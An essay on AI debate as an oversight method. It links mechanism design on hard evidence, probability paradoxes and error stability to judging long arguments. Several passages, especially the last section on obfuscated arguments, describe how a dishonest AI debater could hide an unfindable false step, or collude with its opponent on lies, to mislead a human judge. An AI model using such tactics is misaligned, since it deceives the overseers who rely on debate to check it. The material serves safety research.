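As in Lipman's trial, the refutation does not have to prove the truth. R leaves open the possibility that the pianist plays only blues, but that possibility contradicts player 1's claim that the pianist plays only classical music.

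### When the order of moves matters

By Bull and Watson's Theorem 5, the order makes no difference if the evidence is normal, meaning that each type has one disclosure that proves all it could prove. A static mechanism can then implement any outcome function that a dynamic mechanism can.

In the proof, the referee plays the dynamic mechanism on everyone's behalf. Each player reports his type and presents his maximal evidence, and the referee works out how players of those types would have behaved. As in the strong revelation result, normality ensures that nobody gains a new way to pose as another type.

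If player 2 had time for both recordings, for example, the referee could fine him unless he played both. With time for only one, he needs to play R if player 1 says "X" and Q if player 1 says "Z", because neither recording works against both claims.

Their Theorem 6 covers evidence that is not normal. It shows that a dynamic mechanism never needs more than three stages:

1. The players privately report their types to the referee.
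2. The referee privately tells each player at what point in the original mechanism he would be presenting evidence.
3. The players all present their evidence at the same time.

If every player knows the state, the referee can skip the second stage and let everyone hear the reports. Evidence therefore has to come after the claims, but nobody needs to see another player's evidence before choosing his own. Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, where the parties make opening statements and then present evidence. The theorem assumes that presenting evidence doesn't itself reduce a player's payoff and that each player presents evidence only once.

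The extra rounds in an AI debate are still useful, because they spare the judge from reading a report of a player's type. That report can be as long as the whole argument, and the theorem does not account for the effort of reading it.

### Letting the opponent choose the evidence

In the bet, the player with the evidence attacks the claim, but in AI debate the debater who makes a claim often has to support it, and the opponent chooses which part. The following example, derived here as a mirror image of Bull and Watson's, shows why this works.

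The claimant has the pianist's recordings and wants a venue to believe that the pianist plays both styles, but has time to play only one recording. The opponent knows what the pianist can play and wants the venue to reject the claim, but has no recordings. The claimant says "Y", the opponent names Q or R, and the venue accepts the claim only if the claimant plays the named recording.

| State | What the opponent demands | What the claimant can do | Venue's decision |
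|---|---|---|---|
| X (classical only) | R | Play only Q | Reject |
| Y (both) | Q or R | Play either | Accept |
| Z (blues only) | Q | Play only R | Reject |

The claimant now needs to play only one recording instead of two. Recording Q proves only that the pianist plays classical music, since T(Q) = {X, Y}. The venue can still rule out state X, because the opponent would have demanded R in that state. With complete disclosure, the claimant would have ruled out X by playing R herself.

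These recordings failed the refutability condition when the agent who wanted Y to be believed chose which one to play. Here her opponent chooses the recording, and she has to speak a second time.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies the same problem without an opponent, so comparing the two cases shows what the opponent contributes. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well in both of his previous jobs. The worker can say anything, and the employer cannot fine him for lying and has time to interview only one of the two previous employers.

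Consider a worker who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the employer's chances of making a mistake with these three workers always add up to at least 1. They call this the L-principle.

Whatever the fully qualified worker says, every response by the employer leads to a mistake with at least one of the three workers. Rejecting him is a mistake. If the employer checks the first job and accepts, the worker who did well only in that job can say the same thing and get hired. If he checks the second job and accepts, the worker who did well only in that job can do the same. Choosing among these responses at random therefore cannot bring the total below 1.

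| Employer's rule | Did well in both | Only in the first | Only in the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always check the first job | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check either job with equal probability | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Let an informed opponent choose the job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are the employer's chances of making a mistake with each worker. If the three workers are equally likely, he is wrong at least a third of the time on his own, whatever rule he uses. In the last row, which applies the mirror case to this example, a rival who knows the worker's history chooses which job to check, and the employer is never wrong, even though he makes no more calls than before.

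### From two premises to many

The same reasoning applies to a claim that is true only if all of its n premises are true. Suppose the claimant can prove any true premise but no false ones, and has time to prove only one premise. How much the judge learns depends on who picks that premise.

When a claim rests on n premises and the judge can check only one, what the check shows depends on who picks the premise. If the claimant picks, she can hide any number of false premises as long as one is true. If the judge picks at random and only one premise is false, he finds it with probability 1/n. If an informed opponent picks, he chooses a false premise whenever there is one, so if the premise he chooses turns out to be true, all n are true.

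For example, suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its premises are true, and each premise has an independent 90% chance of being true. The claim has about a 35% chance of being true before anyone checks a premise.

| Who picks the premise | Chance of exposing a single false premise | Chance that all ten are true if the claimant proves the one picked |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | 0% | 35% |
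| The judge, at random | 10% | 39% |
| An informed opponent | 100% | 100% |

All three checks take the judge the same amount of work. When the claimant picks which premise to prove, the judge learns almost nothing from a successful proof, because she can nearly always find one that is true.

The opponent's challenge means the claimant doesn't have to present all her evidence, but she must still have a proof of every premise, since she doesn't know which one he will pick. A claim that the expedition found no coin would fail at once, because nothing proves it.

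*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* studies debates in which debaters can reveal individual facts but cannot make claims about the rest. An honest debater must reveal all K features of the world to show that they are all present, while a dishonest opponent only has to avoid revealing them. If a question depends on even one more feature than each debater has time to reveal, the judge's answer can be as wrong as possible.

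The same paper suggests high-level claims as a remedy. For example, one debater says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear, and the other says that it is a white cat's collar. They narrow the dispute until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the judge can check. Likewise, if a debater claims that all K features are present, the opponent can challenge any one of them, and the judge has to check only that one.

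Irving and colleagues tried a game of this kind with people as debaters and judge. Each debater could reveal only one pixel of a photograph but could say anything about the others. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it is not, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she is right, and the judge learns the pixel's colour without seeing it. They report that lying was extremely difficult for anyone who knew how to play, though they had not yet tested this formally.

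A debate tree whose subclaims are joined by "and" works the same way, except that the opponent picks the premise gradually. In the bank example, Bob's ten choices between halves identify entry 700, just as a ten-digit binary number would. He could name the entry at once, but then Alice would have to write out the whole account first. If he asks for one balance at a time, she has to commit only to the figures on the path to the error.

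When subclaims are joined by "or", the claimant should instead choose which one to prove. One recording in either style is enough to prove that a pianist plays classical music or blues. If the pianist plays only one of them, an opponent who could choose the style would ask for the other. Many claims combine "and" steps with "or" steps, such as the claim that most of a set of coins landed heads.

### Five coins

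Suppose someone tosses five fair coins, giving 32 equally likely results. A speaker who sees the coins wants a listener to believe that at least three landed heads, and may show the listener any two coins that landed heads. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) analyse this problem in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, using five random variables instead of coins.

If the listener accepts any two heads, he is wrong in the 10 cases where exactly two coins landed heads. Accepting only two neighbouring heads reduces the errors to 5. In four of these, exactly two coins landed heads and they are neighbours. In the fifth, coins 1, 3 and 5 landed heads, so the claim is true, but the speaker cannot prove it because no two of the heads are neighbours.

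Glazer and Rubinstein give a better rule than the neighbour rule, with only 4 errors. In van Rooij and de Jaegher's retelling of the problem with coins, the listener divides the coins into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts two heads only if they come from the same group. Any three heads include at least two from the same group, so an honest speaker always succeeds. The errors occur when exactly two coins landed heads and both are in the same group. Van Rooij and de Jaegher mistakenly state that Glazer and Rubinstein proved the neighbour rule optimal.

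Their proof that no rule does better uses the L-principle. Suppose exactly three coins landed heads. Whichever two heads the speaker shows, a speaker with only those two could show them as well, so the listener must either reject the true claim or accept a false one from a speaker with just two of the three heads. There are ten sets of three heads, and each pair belongs to only three of them. Three errors therefore account for at most nine sets, so every rule makes at least four errors, even if the listener randomises his decision.

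Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, had already studied the problem with two debaters. In terms of coins, one debater wants the listener to conclude that most landed heads, and the other that most landed tails. Each may show one coin that supports his side.

If they show their coins at the same time, even the best rule gives an expected 5 errors in 32 cases, one more than the best rule for a single speaker. Neither debater can respond to the other, and under one such rule the result comes down to luck in ten cases. If they take turns, the best rule gives only 3 errors:

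| Coin that the first debater shows as heads | Coins that the second can show as tails to win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, showing coin 1 also commits the first debater to a claim about coin 2, which his opponent can attack. This gives the rule a purpose, though it looks arbitrary because all five coins count equally. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in this setting, every optimal rule has the debaters take turns and makes the strength of a reply depend on the argument it answers.

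They also found signs that people argue this way. They asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better, based on one expert report for each weekday. The opponent has just cited Tuesday's report, and the student has favourable reports for Wednesday and Thursday but may cite only one. About 69% chose Wednesday. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take a reply about Thursday as an admission that Wednesday's report was unfavourable.

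The errors disappear if the first debater can make a claim without showing a coin. He names three coins that he says landed heads, and his opponent wins only by showing that one of them landed tails. If there are at least three heads, he can name three of them and his opponent cannot win. If there are fewer, any three coins he names include a tail, which his opponent can show to win.

| Procedure | Most coins shown | Errors in 32 cases |
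|---|---|---|
| One speaker, any two heads | 2 | 10 |
| One speaker, two neighbouring heads | 2 | 5 |
| One speaker, two heads from the same group | 2 | 4 |
| Two debaters at the same time | 2 | 5 |
| Two debaters in turn | 2 | 3 |
| One names three coins, the other may disprove one | 1 | 0 |

Glazer and Rubinstein mention the last procedure only briefly because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments relate when debaters can only present evidence. It is the closest of the six to AI debate. The first debater's claim is true if at least three coins are heads, so he chooses three. His opponent then chooses one of those three, since all of them must be heads. The listener can decide correctly after seeing at most one coin, even though the first debater's choice is cheap talk and would be uninformative on its own.

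### What the challenge depends on

An honest claimant who can prove all of her premises will pass any challenge, even from an ignorant or malicious opponent. Stopping a dishonest claimant is harder. Besides a set of premises that together entail the conclusion, it requires four things:

- **The opponent knows which premise is false.** If he can only narrow it down to m candidates, he finds it with probability 1/m. With no idea where it is, he does no better than a judge who checks at random. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. They suggest running both debaters on the same model, though a copy may also fail to notice the original's mistakes.
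- **The opponent wants to expose it.** In the mirror case, an opponent who secretly favoured the claimant would demand Q in state X, and the venue would accept a false claim. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but concluded that the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent.
- **The premises keep the same meaning throughout.** If a claimant can wait for the demand for R before deciding what counts as blues, she may be able to satisfy it with a classical piece. Her claim has to rule out such escapes before her opponent chooses where to attack.
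- **The judge checks the chosen premise correctly.** If the venue mistakes a classical piece for blues, the claimant can win in state X even though her opponent made the right demand. Errors in the other direction can hurt an honest claimant, since an opponent who can predict them will demand whichever true premise the judge is likely to reject.

Irving and colleagues tested debates with and without a fixed claim from the dishonest debater. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and a third program judged the debate after seeing only the six pixels they revealed. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. The honest debater won 88.9% of the debates when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the dishonest debater, and the honest debater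 won 74.4%. Holding the dishonest debater to one claim probably explains only part of the difference, because naming the digit also narrowed the judge's choice from ten digits to two.

The judge must also accept that one false premise defeats the claim. Irving and colleagues note that this differs from competitive debating, where debaters lose credit for each argument they leave unanswered. They worry that a judge who sees one of Bob's points refuted may still believe him because another point was more moving.

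Some arguments do not depend on every premise in this way. Ten studies may support a conclusion well even if one is flawed. For such arguments, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

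## Why many reliable steps may leave the conclusion unreliable

So far, a judge who checked a premise could settle whether it was true. But many steps in real arguments are only probable, such as that a study is sound or a witness is honest. Even if an argument is valid and a judge is right to be 99% sure of every step, the conclusion may be much less than 99% likely.

### Intersection and probability

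Hard evidence combines by intersection. If one disclosure proves that the state is in T(e₁) and another proves that it is in T(e₂), together they prove that it is in both. For example, a pianist can prove that they play both classical and blues by playing a piece in each style. The true state lies in every such set, so combining a thousand of them is as reliable as using one.

A probable claim is true in a set of states, but the actual state may lie outside that set. Suppose there are 100 equally likely states and 100 claims, where claim 1 is false only in state 1, claim 2 is false only in state 2, and so on. Each claim is 99% likely to be true, but they are not all true in any state.

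In general, if each of n claims has a probability ε of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most nε. The chance that all are true is therefore at least 1 − nε (or zero, if that is negative) and at most 1 − ε. For 100 claims at 99%, this leaves almost the whole range open:

| How the errors are related | Chance that all 100 claims are true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
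| They all occur together | 99% | All 100 are false |
| They are independent | 37% | Usually one or two are false |
| No two occur together | 0% | Exactly one is false |

Every row has an average of one false claim, so a judge who knows only how reliable the steps are cannot tell these cases apart. She needs each step to be 99.95% reliable to be 95% sure of the conclusion regardless of how the errors are related. Knowing that the errors are independent would barely lower this requirement.

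### Errors with a common cause

Claims that rest on the same assumption tend to fail together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If the first filmed someone who merely looks like the defendant, the second probably filmed that person too. Treating the recordings as independent would overstate the evidence.

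Whether a common cause helps or hurts depends on how the conclusion uses the claims. Suppose there are nine claims, each 80% likely to be true:

| Conclusion | If the errors are independent | If one shared assumption decides all nine |
|---|---|---|
| All nine claims are true | 13% | 80% |
| Most of the claims are true | 98% | 80% |

A shared assumption makes an argument more reliable if the argument needs every claim to be true, because only one thing can go wrong. It weakens an argument that relies on agreement among its claims, because nine claims that are either all true or all false provide no more evidence than one.

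### Accepting claims one at a time

A judge who accepts a conclusion because she accepts each step is using a rule that philosophers call conjunction closure. Under this rule, if it is reasonable to accept each of several claims, it is reasonable to accept that they are all true. Three well-known puzzles put this rule in doubt.

Henry Kyburg presented the **lottery paradox** in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Consider three principles:

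1. It is reasonable to accept any claim that is more than 99% likely.
2. If it is reasonable to accept each of several claims, it is reasonable to accept them all together.
3. It is never reasonable to accept a contradiction.

Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so by the first principle it is reasonable to accept that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. By the second principle, it is reasonable to accept that no ticket will win. But one ticket certainly will win, and accepting both claims breaks the third principle.

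Kyburg gave up the second principle. Others reject the first, arguing that statistics alone do not justify accepting that a ticket will lose, since nobody knows this before the draw. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold short of certainty.

David Makinson's **preface paradox**, from 1965, is harder to blame on statistics. It concerns the author of a long book:

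1. She has checked every statement in the book, so it is reasonable for her to believe each one.
2. She knows that even careful books contain mistakes, so it is reasonable for her to believe that at least one statement is false, and she says so in the preface.
3. By conjunction closure, it is also reasonable for her to believe that every statement is true, which contradicts the preface.

Here the author has researched each statement individually. One reply is that she should speak only of degrees of belief. If her book makes 300 independent statements and she is 99% sure of each, she should be about 5% sure that they are all true, and these degrees of belief don't contradict each other. This reply works for an author, but a judge eventually has to accept or reject something.

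In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concludes that it can be rational to hold inconsistent beliefs. He also partly rehabilitates conjunction as a "lossy" rule. By the bound above, each added premise can lower the conclusion's probability by up to that premise's own risk of error. The author in the preface paradox can safely combine two or three of her statements, but an argument that uses all 300 needs much more reliable premises.

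Jonathan Cohen raised the **conjunction problem in legal proof** in 1977. A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely than not, and a claim often has several elements, such as that the defendant was careless and that this carelessness caused the injury. The problem comes from combining three assumptions:

1. A plaintiff proves a fact by showing that it is more than 50% likely.
2. A plaintiff who proves every element has proved the claim.
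3. The probability that two independent facts are both true is the product of their probabilities.

If two independent elements are each 70% likely, the plaintiff has proved both, yet the whole claim is only 49% likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Philip Dawid proposed measuring evidence by its likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. He argued that, by this measure, several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. Rafal Urbaniak objected that the ratio for a combined claim can be lower than the ratios for its parts. For example, suppose a claim has two independent parts that each start at even odds, and the evidence has a ratio of 10 for one and 1.1 for the other. The ratio for the combined claim is then about 2.7.

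Edward Cheng argues that the court should compare the plaintiff's account with each alternative separately, and Louis Kaplow makes a similar argument. In the example, the chance that both elements are true is 49%, which is higher than the chance that only the first is true (21%), that only the second is true (21%), or that neither is (9%). Urbaniak points out that the alternatives together may still be more likely than the plaintiff's account, as they are here at 51%. The problem grows with the number of elements. With ten independent elements at 70% each, the plaintiff's account is only 2.8% likely, but it is still more likely than any single alternative, the most likely of which is at 1.2%.

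Clermont's *Death of paradox* replaces the third assumption with fuzzy logic, in which a conjunction is as strong as its weakest part. The plaintiff's claim would then keep its 70%. But 70% is the highest value that probability theory allows, and in the lottery the same rule would give 99.9% support to the claim that no ticket wins. Limiting the rule to uncertainty about past events would not solve the problem, because it would also arise if the draw took place yesterday and nobody had seen the result.

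Schwartz and Sober, in *The Conjunction Problem*, drop the second assumption. They argue that a plaintiff must prove each element but that this is not enough to win, and that most jury instructions are consistent with this. In their view, the court must also ask whether the whole claim is more likely than not. Others reach a similar position by having the court assess the plaintiff's whole account against all the evidence at once.

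This answer seems the most convincing for courts, but it is awkward for AI debate, which is meant to spare the judge from assessing the whole argument. She needs a way to limit the risk to the conclusion using only the risks to its parts and how they fit together.

### How far errors spread

Brown-Cohen and colleagues provide such a limit with ρ-stability. Suppose a fixed rule computes the verdict on a claim from the answers to its q subclaims. Each answer may be wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may depend on each other in any way. The claim's decomposition is ρ-stable if the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ρε for every ε above zero and every such pattern of errors. The definition restricts each answer's overall chance of error, not its chance given the other answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because of this distinction.

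When a claim is a conjunction of q true subclaims, the smallest possible ρ is q, because the chance of at least one error can reach qε, as in the bound on conjunctions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a majority vote. Suppose the question is whether most of 600 studies found a drug effective, and 400 of them did. Overturning 100 of these would leave 300 on each side and no majority. If each study is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of favourable studies that are wrong is at most 400ε. The chance that 100 or more are wrong is therefore at most 4ε, since a higher chance would push the average above 400ε. The errors reach this limit if, with probability 4ε, exactly 100 favourable studies chosen at random are wrong, and otherwise none are. So ρ is 4.

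If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the verdict that most are favourable has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. The claim that all 400 favourable studies are sound could be false every time. The value of ρ would still be 4 with 6,000 studies, but it depends heavily on the margin. If a share s of a large number of studies is favourable, the same reasoning gives ρ = s/(s − ½):

| Favourable studies | ρ |
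|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| Two thirds | 4 |
| 55% | 11 |
| 51% | 51 |

A narrow majority can thus be as fragile as a chain of 51 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of yes-or-no functions. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the verdict if all of them were reversed. Each sensitive block gets a nonnegative weight, and for each answer, the weights of the blocks containing it can total at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that these limits allow.

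This is the same problem as finding the most damaging pattern of errors. Multiplying the weights by a small ε turns them into the probabilities of error patterns, and the limit of 1 on each answer becomes a limit of ε on its probability of error. For a conjunction of q true claims, each claim is a block by itself and can have weight 1, so the total is q. In the vote, every block contains at least 100 of the 400 favourable studies. The limits on those studies add up to 400, so the blocks' total weight is at most 4.

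Under this method, stability also depends on which subclaims are true. A true conjunction is fragile, but a false one is stable because every sensitive block must include each false claim, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The opposite holds for "or". For example, if a result has several separate proofs, the verdict changes only if all the sound ones are judged wrong, so ρ is 1.

The risk of error can grow by a factor of ρ at each level of an argument tree. In the bank example, ρ is 2 at each of ten levels, so the risk at the top can be 1,024 times the risk at a leaf. The risk can grow much less in a tree with 27,000 leaves, if the tree has three levels, each claim depends on a vote among 30 subclaims, and every vote is decided by two thirds to one third. It then grows by a factor of at most 64 over the whole tree, so if the judge is wrong about each leaf 0.1% of the time, the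 conclusion is wrong at most 6.4% of the time. If each claim instead needed all 30 of its subclaims to be true, the same error rate at the leaves could make the conclusion wrong every time.

Scientific and legal conclusions that pool many pieces of evidence can therefore withstand some errors if the margin is comfortable. But ρ-stability limits how fast errors grow but does not reduce them. If all 600 drug studies used the same faulty instrument, their agreement would not make the conclusion any safer.

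### Exact checking

A formal proof is a conjunction of all its steps, so its ρ can be very large. But if a computer checks every step exactly, ε is zero and so is ρε, and a proof of a million steps can be as reliable as a proof of ten. A checked derivation is a form of hard evidence, because nobody can produce a valid derivation of a false statement from true premises.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use this difference. A protocol could require debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and to debate only the less precise subclaims.

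Exact checking of the steps still leaves the premises uncertain. For example, a proof that a bridge will carry a certain load may depend on measurements of the steel. But the judge then has to count only the uncertain premises, not the steps. If a proof has five uncertain premises, each 99% likely, its conclusion is at least 95% likely, however long the proof is.

### Tests that sometimes give the wrong answer

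The economic models in earlier sections mostly assume that a sender either can or cannot present a piece of evidence. Ball and Kattwinkel study a receiver who must rely on imperfect tests. The sender reports her type, the receiver chooses a pass-fail test, and each type has some probability of passing it. Anyone can fail on purpose. In an example they take from Roger Myerson, a good pianist can play badly, but a bad one cannot play well.

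Their central idea is a way to rank tests for checking a particular claim. Suppose an honest sender always passes test A and an impostor passes it 20% of the time, while the honest sender passes test B 90% of the time and the impostor 50%. The receiver can imitate B by running A, accepting nine out of ten passes at random, and rejecting every failure. The honest sender is then accepted 90% of the time, as on B, but the impostor only 18%. Test A is therefore more discerning than B for this claim. In general, such a conversion must give the honest sender the same chance as B does, give no other type a better chance than B does, and never make failing A more rewarding than passing it.

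A test is most discerning for a type if it is at least as discerning as every other available test. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if every type has such a test, the receiver can always use it, whatever he and the sender want. Maximal evidence plays the same role in Bull and Watson's strong revelation result. When each test consists of requesting a document that the sender either has or lacks, a document is maximal evidence for a type if and only if the test for that document is most discerning for that type.

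But a test is "most discerning" only relative to the other available tests. If the receiver has just one test, it is the most discerning one he has, even if 99% of impostors pass it. Normal evidence can be uninformative in the same way.

Under normal evidence, imitation is transitive, so if type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 can pass for type 3, then type 1 can pass for type 3. Ball and Kattwinkel find a probabilistic version of this condition. If honest senders always pass, each type's own test is most discerning exactly when, for any three types, type 1's chance of passing for type 3 is at least the product of type 1's chance of passing for type 2 and type 2's chance of passing for type 3. If those two chances are both 80%, for example, type 1 must have at least a 64% chance of passing for type 3. Over a chain of 100 imitations at 99% each, the condition guarantees only a 37% chance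 of the first type passing for the last, the same figure as for 100 independent claims.

A single imperfect check can still be very useful. In one of their examples, each type has its own document, and the receiver fails to notice a wrong document with probability ε. If ε is 5% and a liar would gain $100 by going undetected, a fine of about $5.30 for a detected mismatch is enough to deter her. An honest sender always passes this test, so she never pays the fine.

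Even without fines, the receiver's results improve gradually as his tests improve. Ball and Kattwinkel study a seller who can imperfectly test how much a buyer values a product and can refuse to sell to anyone who fails. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the product costs nothing to make. Without a test, the seller does best to charge everyone $50. Suppose instead that he has a weak test, which a buyer who values the product at $100 has a 61% chance of passing as someone who values it at $50. Their formula then gives prices from about $43 to $57, rising with the buyer's value. As the test approaches perfection, each buyer's price approaches his full value for the product.

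### Senders who cannot predict their evidence

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, study a different kind of uncertainty, in which the sender knows her type but not exactly what evidence she will obtain. She is like a lawyer who calls a witness without being certain what he will say. She chooses how to look for evidence, receives a random set of possible disclosures and presents one of them.

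They extend normality to this case by applying it to each set of evidence she might obtain. Each set must contain one disclosure that only someone with the whole set can make. The receiver can then always ask for that disclosure, as with ordinary normal evidence.

A disclosure that proves the sender's type may still fail this condition. Suppose skilled workers always have a certificate, and half of them also have a reference letter, while unskilled workers have only a letter. The certificate proves that a worker is skilled but not that she also has a letter, so it is not maximal evidence for a worker who has both.

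This can matter when an employer assigns workers to two offices. Skilled workers prefer the first office and unskilled workers prefer the second. The employer wants to send all the unskilled workers and half the skilled ones to the first office. He can do this by sending anyone who shows a letter to the first office and anyone who shows a certificate to the second. Skilled workers who have both will show the letter.

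The plan fails if he insists that workers with both a letter and a certificate show the certificate. He must still send everyone who shows a letter to the first office, because otherwise unskilled workers could avoid it. Workers with both will therefore show the certificate only if it also gets them into the first office. But then skilled workers without a letter will claim to have one, show their certificates and get in too. Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that a disclosure is direct evidence only of what the sender holds, and indirect evidence of her type.

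They also rank the random signals a sender can choose, based on whether the receiver can imitate one by adding noise to another without giving any type a new way to gain. For Ball and Kattwinkel's pass–fail tests, the two rankings agree.

Neither ranking measures how reliable a series of tests is. Ball and Kattwinkel treat several tests as one larger test, whose reliability depends on how the separate errors are related. If an impostor has a 10% chance of passing each of two tests, her chance of passing both is 1% if the errors are independent, but it can be 10% if both tests use the same database.

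A long series of steps can also make an honest sender more likely to be rejected. Suppose an honest debater's argument has 100 true steps, and the judge wrongly rejects each with an independent probability of 1%. If the judge checks every step, the debater fails at least one check 63% of the time. If the judge checks only one step, chosen by an opponent who cannot predict the judge's mistakes, the debater fails 1% of the time. If the opponent can predict them, he can choose a step the judge will wrongly reject whenever there is one, so the debater again fails 63% of the time.

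## False steps that cannot be found and premises that change meaning

An opponent can save the judge from checking a whole argument only by knowing which step is false. A dishonest debater can prevent this by making an argument whose false step neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being false.

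### A number with no visible factors

The standard example is the prime-number debate, in which Alice falsely claims that none of q ranges contains a factor of N, a product of two huge primes. She subdivides any range that Bob disputes.

Bob can prove that N is not prime without finding a factor. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 221 the remainder is 16, so 221 is not prime. The Miller–Rabin test is a stricter version of this check. Since 220 is 55 doubled twice, the test uses the remainders of 2^55 and 2^110. If 221 were prime, either the first remainder would be 1 or one of the two would be 220, but they are 128 and 30. The test can also use bases other than 2, and an odd number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of them. The chance that it passes for 20 random bases is less than one in a trillion.

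This calculation does not require knowing that 221 is 13 × 17. Bob could find those factors by trying every candidate, but he could not do that for RSA-2048, the 617-digit number in Barnes and Christiano's example.

Naming the false range is as hard as finding a factor. The smaller factor of RSA-2048 is below 2^1024. If Bob could always tell which half of a range contained it, he could find it by halving the range 1,024 times. If he guesses, he picks the right range with probability 1/q in each round. With two ranges per round, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

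### Hiding a flaw with coins

Barnes and Christiano show that the same trick works in plain logic. Their example is easier to follow with a coin that nobody has looked at. Alice wants to defend a false claim F, so she says that the coin landed heads, and that if it landed heads, then F is true. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Her second statement is therefore false if the coin landed heads, and her first is false if it landed tails. Each statement has an even chance of being true, but together they entail F, which is false.

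She then supports each of them with two further statements, using coins B and C:

1. If B is heads, then A is heads.
2. If statement 1 is true, then A is heads.
3. If C is heads, then F is true if A is heads.
4. If statement 3 is true, then F is true if A is heads.

| How the coins landed | The only false statement |
|---|---|
| A tails, B heads | 1 |
| A tails, B tails | 2 |
| A heads, C heads | 3 |
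| A heads, C tails | 4 |

Each statement is now 75% likely to be true. Every further level doubles the number of statements and still leaves exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 statements, each more than 99.9% likely to be true, and together they still entail F.

Checking steps at random helps little against such an argument. Suppose the judge thinks an argument with 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one hidden flaw. If the judge checks 100 random steps and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%.

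In a real debate, uncertain claims take the place of the coins. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. A debater who does this many times can assume enough substantial falsehoods to make a false answer easy to defend.

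Several flaws in the argument may not help Bob much. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), consider a debater who exaggerates a count and spreads the surplus evenly over both halves at every split. If Bob can't tell which half is worse, each choice removes about half of the remaining errors. If the argument starts with 16 errors, an average of one remains after four rounds and 1/64 after ten, so he will probably end at a true leaf.

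### Disproving the whole without disproving a part

The economists' notation can show what happens to Bob's proof, although this application is derived here rather than taken from the debate literature. Suppose a claim rests on premises p₁ to pₙ, and each state is described by which of them are true. Bob has a disclosure e that is possible in every state except the one where all the premises are true. With three premises there are eight states, and T(e) contains seven of them. Each premise is true in three of those seven, so e refutes only the claim that all three are true, not any single premise.

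Bob's proof therefore cannot win under a rule that requires him to name a premise and refute it. Lipman's trial did not have this problem, because the plaintiff's lawyer claimed a single figure and her opponent could refute it directly. The lottery does have it. If Alice claims that no ticket will win and splits this into 1,000 claims about single tickets, Bob can prove from the lottery's rules that one of her claims is false, but nobody can say which one before the draw.

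Bob can at least express what he knows if he can give each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Barnes and Christiano had debaters assess each other's statements in this way. Suppose exactly one of four premises is false and Bob has no idea which. He gives the first a 75% chance of being true. He then gives the second 67% if the first is true, the third 50% if the first two are true, and the fourth 0% if the first three are true. The product is zero, which is correct because the argument fails. But a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities for a sound argument, and a judge who checked one step could rarely tell the difference.

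In the prime number example, Bob can show the judge the proof against the whole argument. A computer can run the Miller–Rabin test quickly, and Bob can add a proof that the test is reliable. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate. They think Bob might also persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of N, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts in his favour.

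This solution fails if Bob cannot put his proof into a form the judge can check. An expert may know from long experience with similar problems that an answer is wrong, without having a step-by-step argument. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of many more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a proof people could judge may also be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own calculation is short. If the readable proof needed the cube of the number of steps in the calculation, a million steps would become a billion billion.

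If Bob's proof is long, Alice can make the same claim about it that he makes about hers, that some step is wrong but she can't tell which. The judge then faces two long arguments, each accused of containing a hidden flaw. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

To tell a sound argument from one whose flaw the opponent can't find, the judge would need to know whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there was one. A buyer has the same difficulty with a silent seller, who may be hiding unfavorable evidence or may have none. Barnes and Christiano observe that even an honest debater may not know whether her opponent could have found a flaw, or may know it only from experience that she can't convey.

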